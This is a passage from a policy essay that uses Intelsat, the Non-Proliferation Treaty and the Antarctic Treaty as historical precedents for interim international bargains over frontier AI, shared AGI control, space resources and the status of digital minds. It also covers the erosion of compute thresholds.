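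This concession helped Europe less at first than it appeared to, because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979 and depended on American rockets. The American government had given the Europeans assurances about what it would do if Intelsat made a negative finding. But according to a letter published by the U.S. State Department, the parties disagreed about what counted as a negative finding. The American delegation thought a proposal failed automatically if it did not win two-thirds of the votes, while the other reading required a two-thirds vote for a negative finding.

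The weak rule later suited the US. By 1985 its regulators had approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the US could go ahead even if the other members objected.

### Why the US agreed

According to Forethought, the US accepted less influence later in exchange for early control because all sides expected its lead to shrink. The most important early decision was which type of satellite to use. The telephone company AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford.

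Control mattered less to the US once it had the system it wanted, which covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The US had also needed to move quickly, because new transatlantic cables due by 1966 might have taken much of the business. Even so, American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Shifflet argues instead that the US meant to keep its technical monopoly and leave COMSAT in charge indefinitely. In his account, the Europeans insisted on a time limit because they hoped to acquire American technology and bargain from a stronger position. He cites a former Kennedy official who testified in 1966 that the government had created COMSAT to take and hold a position of leadership. The official's testimony is good evidence that the US wanted to keep its lead, but much weaker evidence that it expected to keep a majority of the votes forever.

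In both accounts, the Europeans expected to grow stronger. The accounts differ on whether the US planned in 1964 to give up control or came to accept this later, under pressure from European plans for regional satellites. If Shifflet is right, Intelsat is weaker evidence that a leader will knowingly agree to give up future control, but stronger evidence that allies can change a leader's mind during the interim period. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributes the system's development to both technology and politics, so the two accounts could both be partly right.

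The US still led in building satellites in 1971. Europe did not launch its first communications satellite until 1974, 16 years after the US. The American share of the traffic was a bigger problem for COMSAT. Washburn told Seavey that COMSAT's managers knew other countries' use would grow faster than American use, and that they saw an international organisation as inevitable. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. Washburn had negotiated the deal himself and was looking back after 14 years, so he may have made the outcome sound more natural than it was. He did admit that COMSAT's chairman seemed to take it as a personal defeat.

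Stalling would also have hurt the US politically. It had created Intelsat largely to win friends, and it could hardly do that while keeping a majority that almost every other member wanted it to give up. The US also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and to reserve radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

### If the lead grows

In 1964, both sides had reason to postpone the final terms. The United States expected its advantage to fade and would probably have had to make concessions eventually, so it lost little by promising to renegotiate. The Europeans could accept poor terms at first because they expected better ones later.

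An intelligence explosion could reverse both calculations by leaving the leader much further ahead at the second-stage date than when it signed. It would then lose more by handing over control, and the other countries would have less to offer it or threaten it with. A leader that expects this should be happy to postpone the difficult questions. As with MacAskill's draft treaty, the other countries should insist on settling the main limits on its power at the start.

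The lead may not grow, however. Chip shortages or slow experiments could hold back AI research, and rivals could copy the leader's methods or steal its models. If the American lead over China narrowed even as AI did more of the research, Intelsat would be a better guide. But any AGI project would also be less likely to come to dominate the world, so there would be less need for a handover.

### How AGI differs from satellites

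Hadshar and MacAskill discuss several other differences in their Intelsat study for Forethought, mainly asking how each would affect the creation of a joint project. Some would have the opposite effect on a later handover.

Hadshar and MacAskill compare a satellite communications market of about $23 billion with an AI market of over $600 billion, and AGI might be worth vastly more. They argue that the larger value makes agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal to an ally. But the leader would also have to give up much more at the second stage. A cut from 61 to 40 percent of the votes is easier to accept in a telephone and television network than in a project that might run most of the economy.

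AI's military value makes both stages harder, because the US might refuse to share technology that could also improve its weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence work. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest starting with a few trusted allies, or giving only the founders full access to the technology. Intelsat had a milder form of this problem because American export controls kept some technical information from its members. Several members suspected the US of using military secrecy as an excuse to protect its monopoly.

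Intelsat's definitive agreement exempted satellite systems used solely for national security, so the US could share control of the civilian network while keeping control of its military one. Governments may not be able to separate civilian from military AGI, since the same model could design both medicines and weapons. Hadshar and MacAskill hope that AI monitoring might keep a shared model out of military use, but the US would have to trust that monitoring before it gave up control.

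American dependence on allied suppliers is a better reason for optimism. The US needed no foreign technology to build communications satellites, but its AI companies rely on foreign chip suppliers. This gives allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, although Hadshar and MacAskill warn that it could also slow the negotiations. They add that the dependence could end if the US built its own chip industry or already had enough chips to develop AGI. Allies therefore may not have this leverage at the second stage.

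Private ownership is probably an obstacle to both stages. Governments had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled every American launcher. Congress had created COMSAT to work with other countries. But private companies lead AGI development and own most of the chips, so a government that wanted to hand over control would first have to acquire it.

### How much one success can show

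Hadshar and MacAskill are right to call Intelsat a proof of concept, because it shows that a leading power can agree to give up control. The US accepted a large loss of control even though it could veto the new rules, the default rule favoured it, and no arbiter could force it to sign.

But one success cannot show how often leading powers keep such promises. Even if they kept only one in twenty, someone looking for a kept promise could find one. Intelsat also cannot show what a government would do if it thought giving up control might endanger its survival. After 1973 the US still had its rockets, its military satellites and up to 40 percent of the votes, and it could have built another network if Intelsat had gone badly.

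## Does an unequal interim bargain become permanent? The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The US gave up its majority in Intelsat, but the five states that kept nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) still have them. The treaty took effect in 1970 for a first term of 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it, and they made it permanent. An AI settlement that lets a few countries keep the most powerful systems could also become permanent.

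### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the US, the Soviet Union, the UK, France and China qualified. They promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries get them. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they gained a right to share in civilian nuclear technology and, under Article VI, a promise of disarmament negotiations.

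A non-nuclear state had to bring its inspection agreement with the agency into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. Article VI, however, only requires members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, and nobody has the job of judging whether the five are negotiating in good faith.

The non-nuclear states cannot add a deadline by themselves. An amendment needs a majority of all treaty members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, so any one of the five can block it.

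### Why the treaty had a time limit

The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. The political scientist Michal Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that America's European allies insisted on one. German officials feared that the treaty would hold back their industry. The Italian delegate compared a permanent commitment to an iron corset, which might burst as conditions changed. Switzerland argued that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves forever if the nuclear states failed to limit their own weapons.

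Italy proposed that the treaty renew itself automatically, with each government free to leave at the end of a term. The Soviet Union rejected this easy exit. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, about as long as nuclear weapons had then existed, though Germany had wanted five to ten. According to research that Onderco cites, about half of international security treaties have a limited term, and the average is five years.

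Article X(2) required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of all members would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A member could also withdraw at any time with three months' notice, but only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. MIRI's draft agreement on AI uses the same test for withdrawal.

The NPT therefore set a date for its second stage and narrowly limited what the conference could decide. It had no arbiter, and its default rule was unclear. Some developing countries said the treaty would expire in 1995 if the conference reached no decision, while others held that only a conference could decide its future.

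### The choices in 1995

By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because the US had given them military assistance and security guarantees. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries with more than 100 members in the treaty. Many of them thought the nuclear states had done too little to disarm.

Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, set out the options before the conference. They differed most in what would happen when a term ended:

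| Option | At the end of the term |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There is no end date |
| One fixed period, such as 25 years | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods with a "red light" | The treaty continues unless members vote to stop it |
| Successive periods with a "green light" | The treaty ends unless members vote to continue it |
| Two years, to force a ban on nuclear tests | Members meet again to decide |

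Bunn warned that the two-year plan was probably illegal, because the treaty provided for only one extension conference. Members might find in 1997 that they had no lawful way to renew the treaty. A short extension would also tempt some countries to prepare nuclear weapons in case the treaty ended.

As a compromise, he suggested successive 25-year periods with a red light. The treaty could then last forever, but the non-nuclear states would keep some bargaining power. South Africa had raised this idea at a preparatory meeting but failed to unite the non-aligned countries behind it. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided over the conference, also preferred a rolling 25-year extension.

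### How indefinite extension won

The treaty had 178 members when the conference opened, so any extension needed 90 votes, and an absence had the same effect as a no vote. Barely half of the members had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994. If attendance had been no better in 1995, indefinite extension would have needed the votes of nearly every country present.

The nuclear states lobbied hard. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report from a British disarmament group, describes ambassadors and trade representatives travelling from capital to capital to collect promises of support. Only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities or programmes. The issue was remote for many of the others, who were happy to trade their votes for aid or commercial favours.

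Some governments faced more direct pressure. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) records a discussion among diplomats who took part in the conference. According to this record, the White House asked Mexico's leaders to silence the head of their delegation and Venezuela's leaders to remove theirs. Both men had proposed alternatives to indefinite extension. Mexico was in a currency crisis and was poorly placed to quarrel with Washington.

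Most non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot to protect them from this kind of pressure. Western governments wanted an open one, and US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that countries should take responsibility for their votes. The delegates never settled the question.

But pressure explains only part of the result. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, Air University Press' review of Onderco's book, the US relied heavily on partners with influence over other countries. Eastern European governments wanted to join the European Union, which supported indefinite extension. Gore helped persuade Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's deputy president, to support it too.

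South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Nelson Mandela's new government had great moral authority. Its support for indefinite extension kept the non-aligned countries from forming a common position against it. South Africa also proposed principles for judging progress on disarmament, which gave hesitant governments something in return for their votes.

On 5 May Canada submitted a resolution for indefinite extension with 104 signatures, well over the 90 votes required. Dhanapala still wanted to avoid a vote. So did many supporters of indefinite extension, since a narrow or bitter victory might have led the losers to withdraw. He therefore asked members to agree that a majority existed, which even opponents could accept as a fact. The draft decision released by the United Nations (1995) states that the treaty will continue indefinitely "as a majority exists among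 States party to the Treaty".

The conference adopted the decision without a vote on 11 May.

### What the non-nuclear states received

The conference adopted two other decisions and a resolution alongside the extension:

- **A stronger review process.** Members would hold a review conference every five years, with more preparatory meetings, to assess past promises and plan further steps.
- **Principles and objectives.** They called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996, a ban on making fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
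- **A resolution on the Middle East.** It endorsed a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but did not name Israel.

Egypt obtained the Middle East resolution by threatening to call for a vote on the extension. The threat worked because Dhanapala and the US were determined to avoid a vote. A single country willing to disrupt the final step therefore won a concession the others had not planned to offer.

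The nuclear states took care that the extension did not depend on any of these promises. The diplomats Onderco and Nuti interviewed recalled that the drafters put the three decisions on separate lines so nobody could read the extension as conditional. Some governments later argued that it was conditional because the conference had adopted the other two decisions first.

The non-nuclear states might have got more from the treaty. The US had been willing to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, but it never needed to offer one.

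### Did the promises hold?

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the treaty's extension. In June France announced a series of up to eight tests, which began in September. France claimed that it needed the tests to sign a ban in 1996, and China said it would stop testing once a ban was in force (Acronym Institute, 1995).

Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, on schedule, but it has never taken effect because several countries, including the US and China, have not ratified it. There is still no treaty against making fissile material for weapons, and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. When the 2015 review conference took up a proposal for talks on the zone, the US blocked the final document.

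The warhead numbers look more encouraging at first. By common estimates, the world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1970, about 70,000 in 1986, and nearly 40,000 again in 1995. It now has roughly 12,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

These figures do not fit neatly with either side's account of the extension. Critics say the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage, and that disarmament then stalled. But the number of warheads nearly doubled in the treaty's first 16 years, while the vote on extension was still to come, and fell by more than two-thirds after the vote. The end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow probably affected warhead numbers far more than Article VI did.

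The cuts also left all five states with nuclear weapons. China is enlarging its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired. Cutting warheads from 40,000 to 12,000 makes the world safer in some ways, but it does not end the inequality between states that may have the bomb and states that may not.

The weeks just before the 1995 conference offer better evidence that the coming decision on extending the treaty gave non-nuclear states leverage. On 4 April the UK announced that it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later Britain and France dropped their demand that a test ban allow safety tests. On 11 April the UN Security Council updated its promises to help non-nuclear states threatened with nuclear weapons. Some of this would have happened anyway, but the timing suggests that the coming decision helped bring it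 about.

### The case that permanence was worth it

Defenders of the extension argue that the non-nuclear states gained too, because a permanent treaty protects them from each other. In the mid-1960s, American experts thought more than ten additional countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only four states outside the original five have them today: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances and the cost of nuclear programmes, as well as the NPT, held countries back.

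This security benefit also made the non-nuclear states' leverage weaker than it looked. To use it, they would have had to threaten a treaty that kept their own neighbours from building bombs. If the treaty had collapsed, the five nuclear-weapon states would still have had their weapons, and the others would have faced new nuclear rivals. The Acronym Institute's report describes the non-nuclear states as both wanting and fearing this leverage.

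An expert quoted in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* adds that the treaty's permanence helped members reach later agreements, including 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and an action plan in 2010. These agreements show that the nuclear states were still willing to make promises after 1995, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could hold those states to them.

Bunn's red-light option would probably have kept most of the security while preserving some leverage over the nuclear states. The treaty would have continued past 2020 unless a majority voted to stop it, so one unhappy country could not have ended it, but the nuclear states would have had a reason to show progress before that date. The option might not have brought disarmament, since those states consider their weapons vital to their security, but it could have made breaking their promises more damaging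 to them.

### The ban treaty and the 2026 conference

Without a renewal vote, non-nuclear states had to look for other ways to apply pressure. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. It took effect in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty's supporters have no means of applying it to those states.

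They also have little power at the review conferences. A majority was enough to make the NPT permanent, but the conferences work by consensus, so almost any member can block new commitments. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document, as did the one that closed on 22 May 2026.

The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward.

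Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) also attributes the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022 to a single regional dispute in each case. On this view, the failures are weak evidence about the 1995 bargain. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a second reason: the five nuclear states were unwilling to talk seriously about disarmament.

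The drafts support Chatham House's view. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, even though they disagreed about much else. The first draft affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version omitted that principle. So even if the US and Iran had settled their dispute, the non-nuclear states would have received little.

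The non-nuclear states would have gained one useful thing, a structured discussion of the nuclear states' own progress reports at the next conference, in 2031. The US proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately, but Russia and China objected, so those paragraphs failed with the rest of the draft.

### A bargain over frontier AI

Suppose a few countries keep frontier AI, and the others agree not to build it in return for benefits, such as the profits and model access that MacAskill proposes for countries in good standing. After ten years, the members must decide what replaces this interim arrangement. The history of the NPT suggests that the result will depend heavily on what happens if they cannot agree.

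Some invented numbers show why. They measure how good each outcome would be for each side:

| Outcome after ten years | Frontier states | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| The interim terms continue | 10 | 3 |
| The treaty collapses | 8 | 1 |
| Frontier training stops until there is a deal | 4 | 2 |
| Both sides share control | 7 | 6 |

If the interim terms continue by default, the frontier states have no reason to share control, since their payoff would fall from 10 points to 7. If the treaty collapses by default, they might give up as much as 2 points to save it, but they would lose 3 by sharing control. The other countries would also hurt themselves by letting it collapse. Both sides would therefore probably settle for modest concessions, much as they did in 1995.

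The third default, under which frontier training has to stop, changes the outcome. The frontier states get 4 without a deal and 7 with shared control, so they have a good reason to share control. The other countries lose only 1 point by holding out. A default rule helps the weaker side most when it hurts the stronger side more than the weaker one, though this one would work only if somebody could make the frontier states stop training.

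The voting rule matters too, but having a majority is not enough. The non-aligned countries made up more than half of the NPT's members and still could not agree on an alternative. In an AI treaty, a country that relied on a frontier state for its models could be even easier to pressure than Mexico was. The drafters could make the ballot secret and guarantee the country's benefits for some years after the vote, however it voted. Gore's objection to secrecy has some force, because citizens could not see how their government had voted. But I expect open ballots would favour the states that control the benefits.

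The order of concessions was perhaps the most avoidable mistake in 1995. The non-nuclear states immediately agreed to extend the treaty permanently, in exchange for steps the nuclear states were to take later. They could have renewed it for a shorter time and made it permanent only after the test ban was in force. An AI treaty could likewise run for two or three years at a time, with each renewal following a transfer of control that others can check, such as new votes on the model specification or a foreign government's power to shut down a data centre.

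With short terms, countries might secretly prepare to build their own frontier AI in case the treaty ended, which is the danger Bunn described. A red light would reduce this danger, because the limits on everyone would continue unless a large group voted to lift them. The drafters could also let the frontier states' privileges expire while keeping the other countries' limits in place. Under the NPT, the privileges and limits would end together, so members could not threaten to end the privileges without threatening their own protection.

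The argument that permanence was worth it would also be weaker for AI. A country without nuclear weapons benefits a good deal if its neighbours have none either, even while the five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs. But if the main danger from AI is that developers lose control of superintelligence, that danger comes from the frontier states, and a treaty that restrains only other states would leave most of it in place.

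## Can rival claims be suspended? The Antarctic Treaty

Governments could not agree on who owned Antarctica, so in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty they suspended their claims and wrote rules for living with the disagreement. The claims remain unresolved, but the suspension still holds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, settled at the outset which countries could keep nuclear weapons. If governments could suspend rival claims to the gains from advanced AI, as they did in Antarctica, they could put off the most divisive part of a settlement.

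### How the freeze works

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the UK. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap on and around the Antarctic Peninsula, where Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British landing party in 1952. Other countries recognise none of the claims. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the US and Russia also maintain a "basis of claim", meaning grounds for making their own claims.

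These nine countries and three others with scientists in the region signed United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) in Washington. The first paragraph of Article IV protects every country's existing position:

- A claimant gives up nothing by joining.
- A country with only a basis of claim keeps that as well.
- No country has to change its view on whether anyone else's claim is valid.

While the treaty is in force, the second paragraph bars countries from making new claims or enlarging old ones, and nothing they do in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim.

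Suppose Argentina builds three new stations in the disputed area and Britain closes its only one. International law often treats long, unchallenged occupation as evidence of ownership, so Britain would normally have to respond. Under Article IV, it can stay away for 50 years without weakening its claim.

Other articles of the treaty make the freeze on claims easier to trust. They ban military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may support research. Any voting member can inspect any station at any time without asking permission, whereas under MIRI's draft agreement on AI either the US or China could block an inspection.

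The twelve original signatories have permanent votes. A country that joins later earns a vote by conducting "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station, and keeps it only while the research continues. This gives newcomers a peaceful way to gain influence, though the existing voters must agree that they qualify.

### A first stage that never ended

The Antarctic Treaty sets no deadline for settling ownership, and the freeze on claims continues by default. Disputes go to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved consents. The lack of a compulsory arbiter was probably an advantage, because a country that expected a court to reject its claim would have had a reason to leave the treaty.

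Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any voting member has been able to call a conference to review it. A majority at the conference can approve changes, but every voting member must then ratify them. If any voting member has not ratified them within two years, any party can withdraw from the treaty by giving two years' notice. No government has called the conference, perhaps because a failed amendment would allow any party to leave.

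The freeze left open who could mine. In 1988, after six years of talks, the voting members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. The convention was the nearest thing to a second stage, but it could not take effect without the claimants, and it failed after Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not join.

The parties agreed to a ban instead. *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in Madrid in October 1991 and in force since 1998, forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. Tribunals set up to settle disputes under the Protocol cannot rule on matters covered by Article IV of the treaty.

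People sometimes say that the mining ban expires in 2048. As ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol* explains, it is indefinite, and 2048 is only when a member can first request a review. The rules for changing the ban are strict both before and after that date:

| | Before 2048 | At a review conference from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | All voting members | A majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991 |
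| To bring it into force | Ratification by all voting members | Ratification by three-quarters of voting members, including all 26 |
| If ratification stalls | The ban continues | After three years, any party may give two years' notice and leave the Protocol |

Even after 2048, any of those 26 states could therefore keep an amendment from taking effect. The important difference is that countries could withdraw, but only after a conference had adopted a change to the mining ban. That would take the votes of at least 20 of the 26, so a single country that wanted to mine could not withdraw on its own. Any change must also include a binding system for deciding which mining is acceptable, and the parties failed to bring one into force last time. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, the first withdrawal could take effect in 2053, and the country that left would still be bound by the freeze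 on claims.

### Where the system is under strain

Some claimants have tried to protect possible rights to the seabed. Australia in 2004 and Argentina in 2009 gave a UN commission data on the continental shelf off their Antarctic claims, and the commission took no action on those areas. Claimants argue that rights to the shelf come automatically with the land. Countries that reject the land claims can see the filings as an attempt to enlarge those claims.

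Resource surveys raise a similar problem. Russian ships have done seismic surveys of the Antarctic seabed. Russia describes these as science, but the data could also help an oil company, so an inspector who saw everything on board might still be unable to tell whether the survey broke the mining ban. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, suggests that China may turn to minerals after 2048, though for now it is mainly interested in marine life.

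Making new decisions has also become harder. Ferrada's *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026) counts 29 voting members among the 58 parties, and any one of the 29 can block a decision. Belarus applied for voting status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Ferrada argues that the two applications became politically linked after Russia invaded Ukraine, so opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. Neither succeeded at the 2025 meeting in Milan, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025).

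Both countries failed again at Hiroshima in May 2026, along with Türkiye. China and Russia also blocked special protection for emperor penguins, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, reported that a separate commission on Antarctic marine life ended its October talks without revising krill fishing rules and, for the tenth year in a row, without creating a new marine reserve.

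None of this has broken the freeze on claims. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports that American inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January, and that the Hiroshima meeting created two protected areas. The rule that everyone must agree makes it hard to respond to new problems, but also hard to undo the freeze.

### Why it lasted

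Four conditions probably made the freeze work. Antarctica was worth little at the time, since nobody could mine it at a profit. Countries could put off their claims without losing them, because Article IV preserved those claims and the land would still be there. Large operations were easy to see on an empty continent. Only twelve governments had to agree at the start.

The treaty is a single case, so nobody can tell how much each condition mattered. Krill is a rough test of the first condition, because it is valuable now and governments have been unable to agree on new rules for catching it. But China and Russia would give up little by protecting penguins, and they blocked that too, so low value does not guarantee agreement. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* attributes the deadlock to rivalries from outside the region, and reports that many delegations had instructions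 to limit or avoid contact with the Russians.

A freeze also has drawbacks. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, complains that Antarctic resources have gone undeveloped because the treaty gave nobody property rights, while Arctic countries with clear rights have enjoyed a boom. Thick ice would have made most Antarctic mining uneconomic anyway, which weakens the comparison. The objection would be much stronger for resources that people could use profitably.

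### Space resources

Space is the most natural candidate for another freeze on rival claims. Hardly anyone earns money from mining it yet, and few countries could. Governments can also define their claims fairly precisely, whether to a crater on the Moon or a whole star system.

MacAskill suggests reading the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as already forbidding whoever arrives first from seizing resources. Article II, quoted in The Independent's *Who owns space?*, rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". O’Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, also argues that the treaty prevents states from making exclusive first-come claims.

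Under this reading, governments would not have to negotiate a new treaty. The existing one has 114 parties, including all the major space powers, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the space frontier*. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which declares space resources the common heritage of mankind, has only 17 parties, none of them a major space power.

However, Article I of the Outer Space Treaty promotes the use of space, and supporters of mining say that taking ore does not appropriate the Moon, just as catching fish does not appropriate the sea. Durrani, in *Interpreting “Space Resources Obtained”*, concludes that neither the treaty nor customary law settles whether mining is allowed. Durrani finds even the American space-mining law of 2015 ambiguous, because it might give companies rights only to resources they have already obtained.

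The US is also trying to establish the opposite reading. In 2020, President Trump issued an executive order rejecting the idea of space as a global commons, and NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, partly to set a precedent for owning extracted resources. How countries act under a treaty can count as evidence of what it means, so MacAskill's reading will probably become harder to defend if other countries wait to object.

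Even if every government accepted his reading, copying Article IV would not be enough. A research station gives its owner little power, so there is little reason to build one for territorial gain if it can't support a legal claim. A large industry in space would make its owner richer and stronger even if no one recognised its title. Forethought adds that whoever was established there first would have a strategic advantage, because everyone else would still have to escape Earth's gravity. Governments would therefore have to restrict the activity itself, as the Madrid Protocol does with mining. *How to make the future better* includes such restrictions among its options, for example requiring approval from several countries before anyone uses a resource.

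Other countries would probably notice a large mine on the Moon, but interstellar probes would be much harder to detect. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could send a one-kilogram probe towards each of ten billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light. One missed launch could matter for a very long time if the first arrivals fortified their star systems. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that later trade would still reflect who started with what. A reader replied that rival powers might keep competing and changing, which would make the first division less final.

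A freeze that began before any country had an industry in space would require little sacrifice and give countries that are behind a chance to catch up. If it began after one country had established itself there, it would protect that country's lead. The restrictions would therefore have to be in force before then, even if they stayed dormant until space mining grew.

### Shares in the output of AGI

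The parties could leave open who owns 30 percent of an AGI project's profits, but a claim defined by profits could miss some of the project's value. A developer could also use AGI for its own research, weapons or lobbying without selling anything. Accountants would see no revenue from these uses, and inspectors would struggle to say what they were worth.

Delay would probably favour the leader as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model in which two economies follow the same faster-than-exponential path, but one is a period ahead. If their sizes at time *t* are *e* raised to the powers (*t* + 1)² and *t*², the leader is *e*²ᵗ⁺¹ times as large as the follower. That is 2.7 times at the start, about 20 times after one period and about 150 times after two. With ordinary exponential growth, the leader would stay 2.7 times as large.

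The model only illustrates how waiting could change the balance of power even if nobody broke a rule, and the follower might catch up by copying the leader's technology. But while a claimant could leave Antarctica and lose nothing, a country that waited two periods for its share of AGI would be bargaining with a far stronger opponent.

Governments could reduce this problem by putting the disputed share in trust. A neutral body would hold 30 percent of the equity and collect the profits, and nobody could vote the shares or spend the profits until the parties agreed on who owned what. The trust would hold a percentage because a fixed sum would soon look trivial as the project grew. The developer could still use its AI in the meantime, so the parties might also have to reserve some computing power, which inspectors could probably measure more easily than the value of private research. That would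 mean sharing control of the project, so the ownership question would no longer really be suspended.

### The legal status of digital minds

Governments might also put off deciding whether AI systems can have permanent rights. A law modelled on Article IV would neither recognise nor deny their claims, and nothing done in the meantime would count as a precedent. One reason to wait is uncertainty about which AI systems are conscious. Another is that rights granted too early could be hard to revoke, especially voting rights for beings that can copy themselves.

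The claims would be difficult to define. If a developer makes a thousand copies of a model, the law might treat them as one claimant or a thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what death would mean for a being that its owner could restore from stored weights.

Breaches would also be hard to detect. A developer could mistreat an AI system inside a private data centre, or train it to deny that it has feelings. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to lead companies to make some systems seem human and train others to deny any interest in rights. Either kind of training could spoil the evidence needed for a later decision.

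Waiting would suit the owners of AI systems, who could go on using them as property. If the systems can suffer, granting them rights later would not undo what had already happened to them, whereas an Antarctic claimant loses nothing by waiting. The systems would also have no seat at the negotiations, unlike Argentina or Britain.

A complete freeze therefore seems wrong for this case, but governments could postpone deciding the permanent status of AI systems if they adopted some modest protections at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a right against torture and an option for an AI system to have itself turned off. Governments could also require developers to keep the weights of retired models, and forbid training systems to give a particular answer about whether they are conscious. These rules would impose some burden, and inspectors would need access to training records to enforce them.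 But the rules would preserve more of the evidence for whoever eventually had to decide.

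## Do temporary limits on AI expire, tighten or erode?

The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has held since 1961 without needing renewal. Limits on AI have been much less durable so far. Presidents and companies have withdrawn several of them early. The limit that treaty drafters favor most, a cap on training compute, becomes weaker every year even if the cap stays the same.

### Four outcomes

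A temporary limit may end on schedule. This is likely if it lapses unless renewed, because its supporters then have to reach a new agreement by a fixed date, and a few determined opponents can stop them. A limit can also be set to end when a condition is met, such as the repair of a fault, rather than on a date.

Governments may instead keep renewing the limit until it is permanent in practice, or make it permanent in a single step, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995. This tends to happen when the people who benefit from the limit control its renewal, or when it continues by default and its opponents can't gather enough votes to end it. Officials often tighten such limits over time by closing loopholes.

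A limit can also lose force while formally remaining in place. Advances in technology might make a numerical threshold obsolete, or inspectors might stop visiting. Neither change requires a vote, so opponents can get most of what they want without a public argument about repeal.

A temporary limit can also be repealed early. Rules that were easy to make are usually easy to repeal, so limits that rest on one president's order or one company's policy are the most vulnerable.

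### How a compute threshold loses force

A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the trained model can do. As researchers find better algorithms and data, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. MIRI cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. But that treaty limited the size of the explosion itself, so countries could not get around it by designing better bombs.

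If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP permits a model that would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ FLOP to train when the cap was set. For example, if efficiency triples each year, MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would after three years permit a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This raises the effective limit 27-fold without any change to the legal limit.

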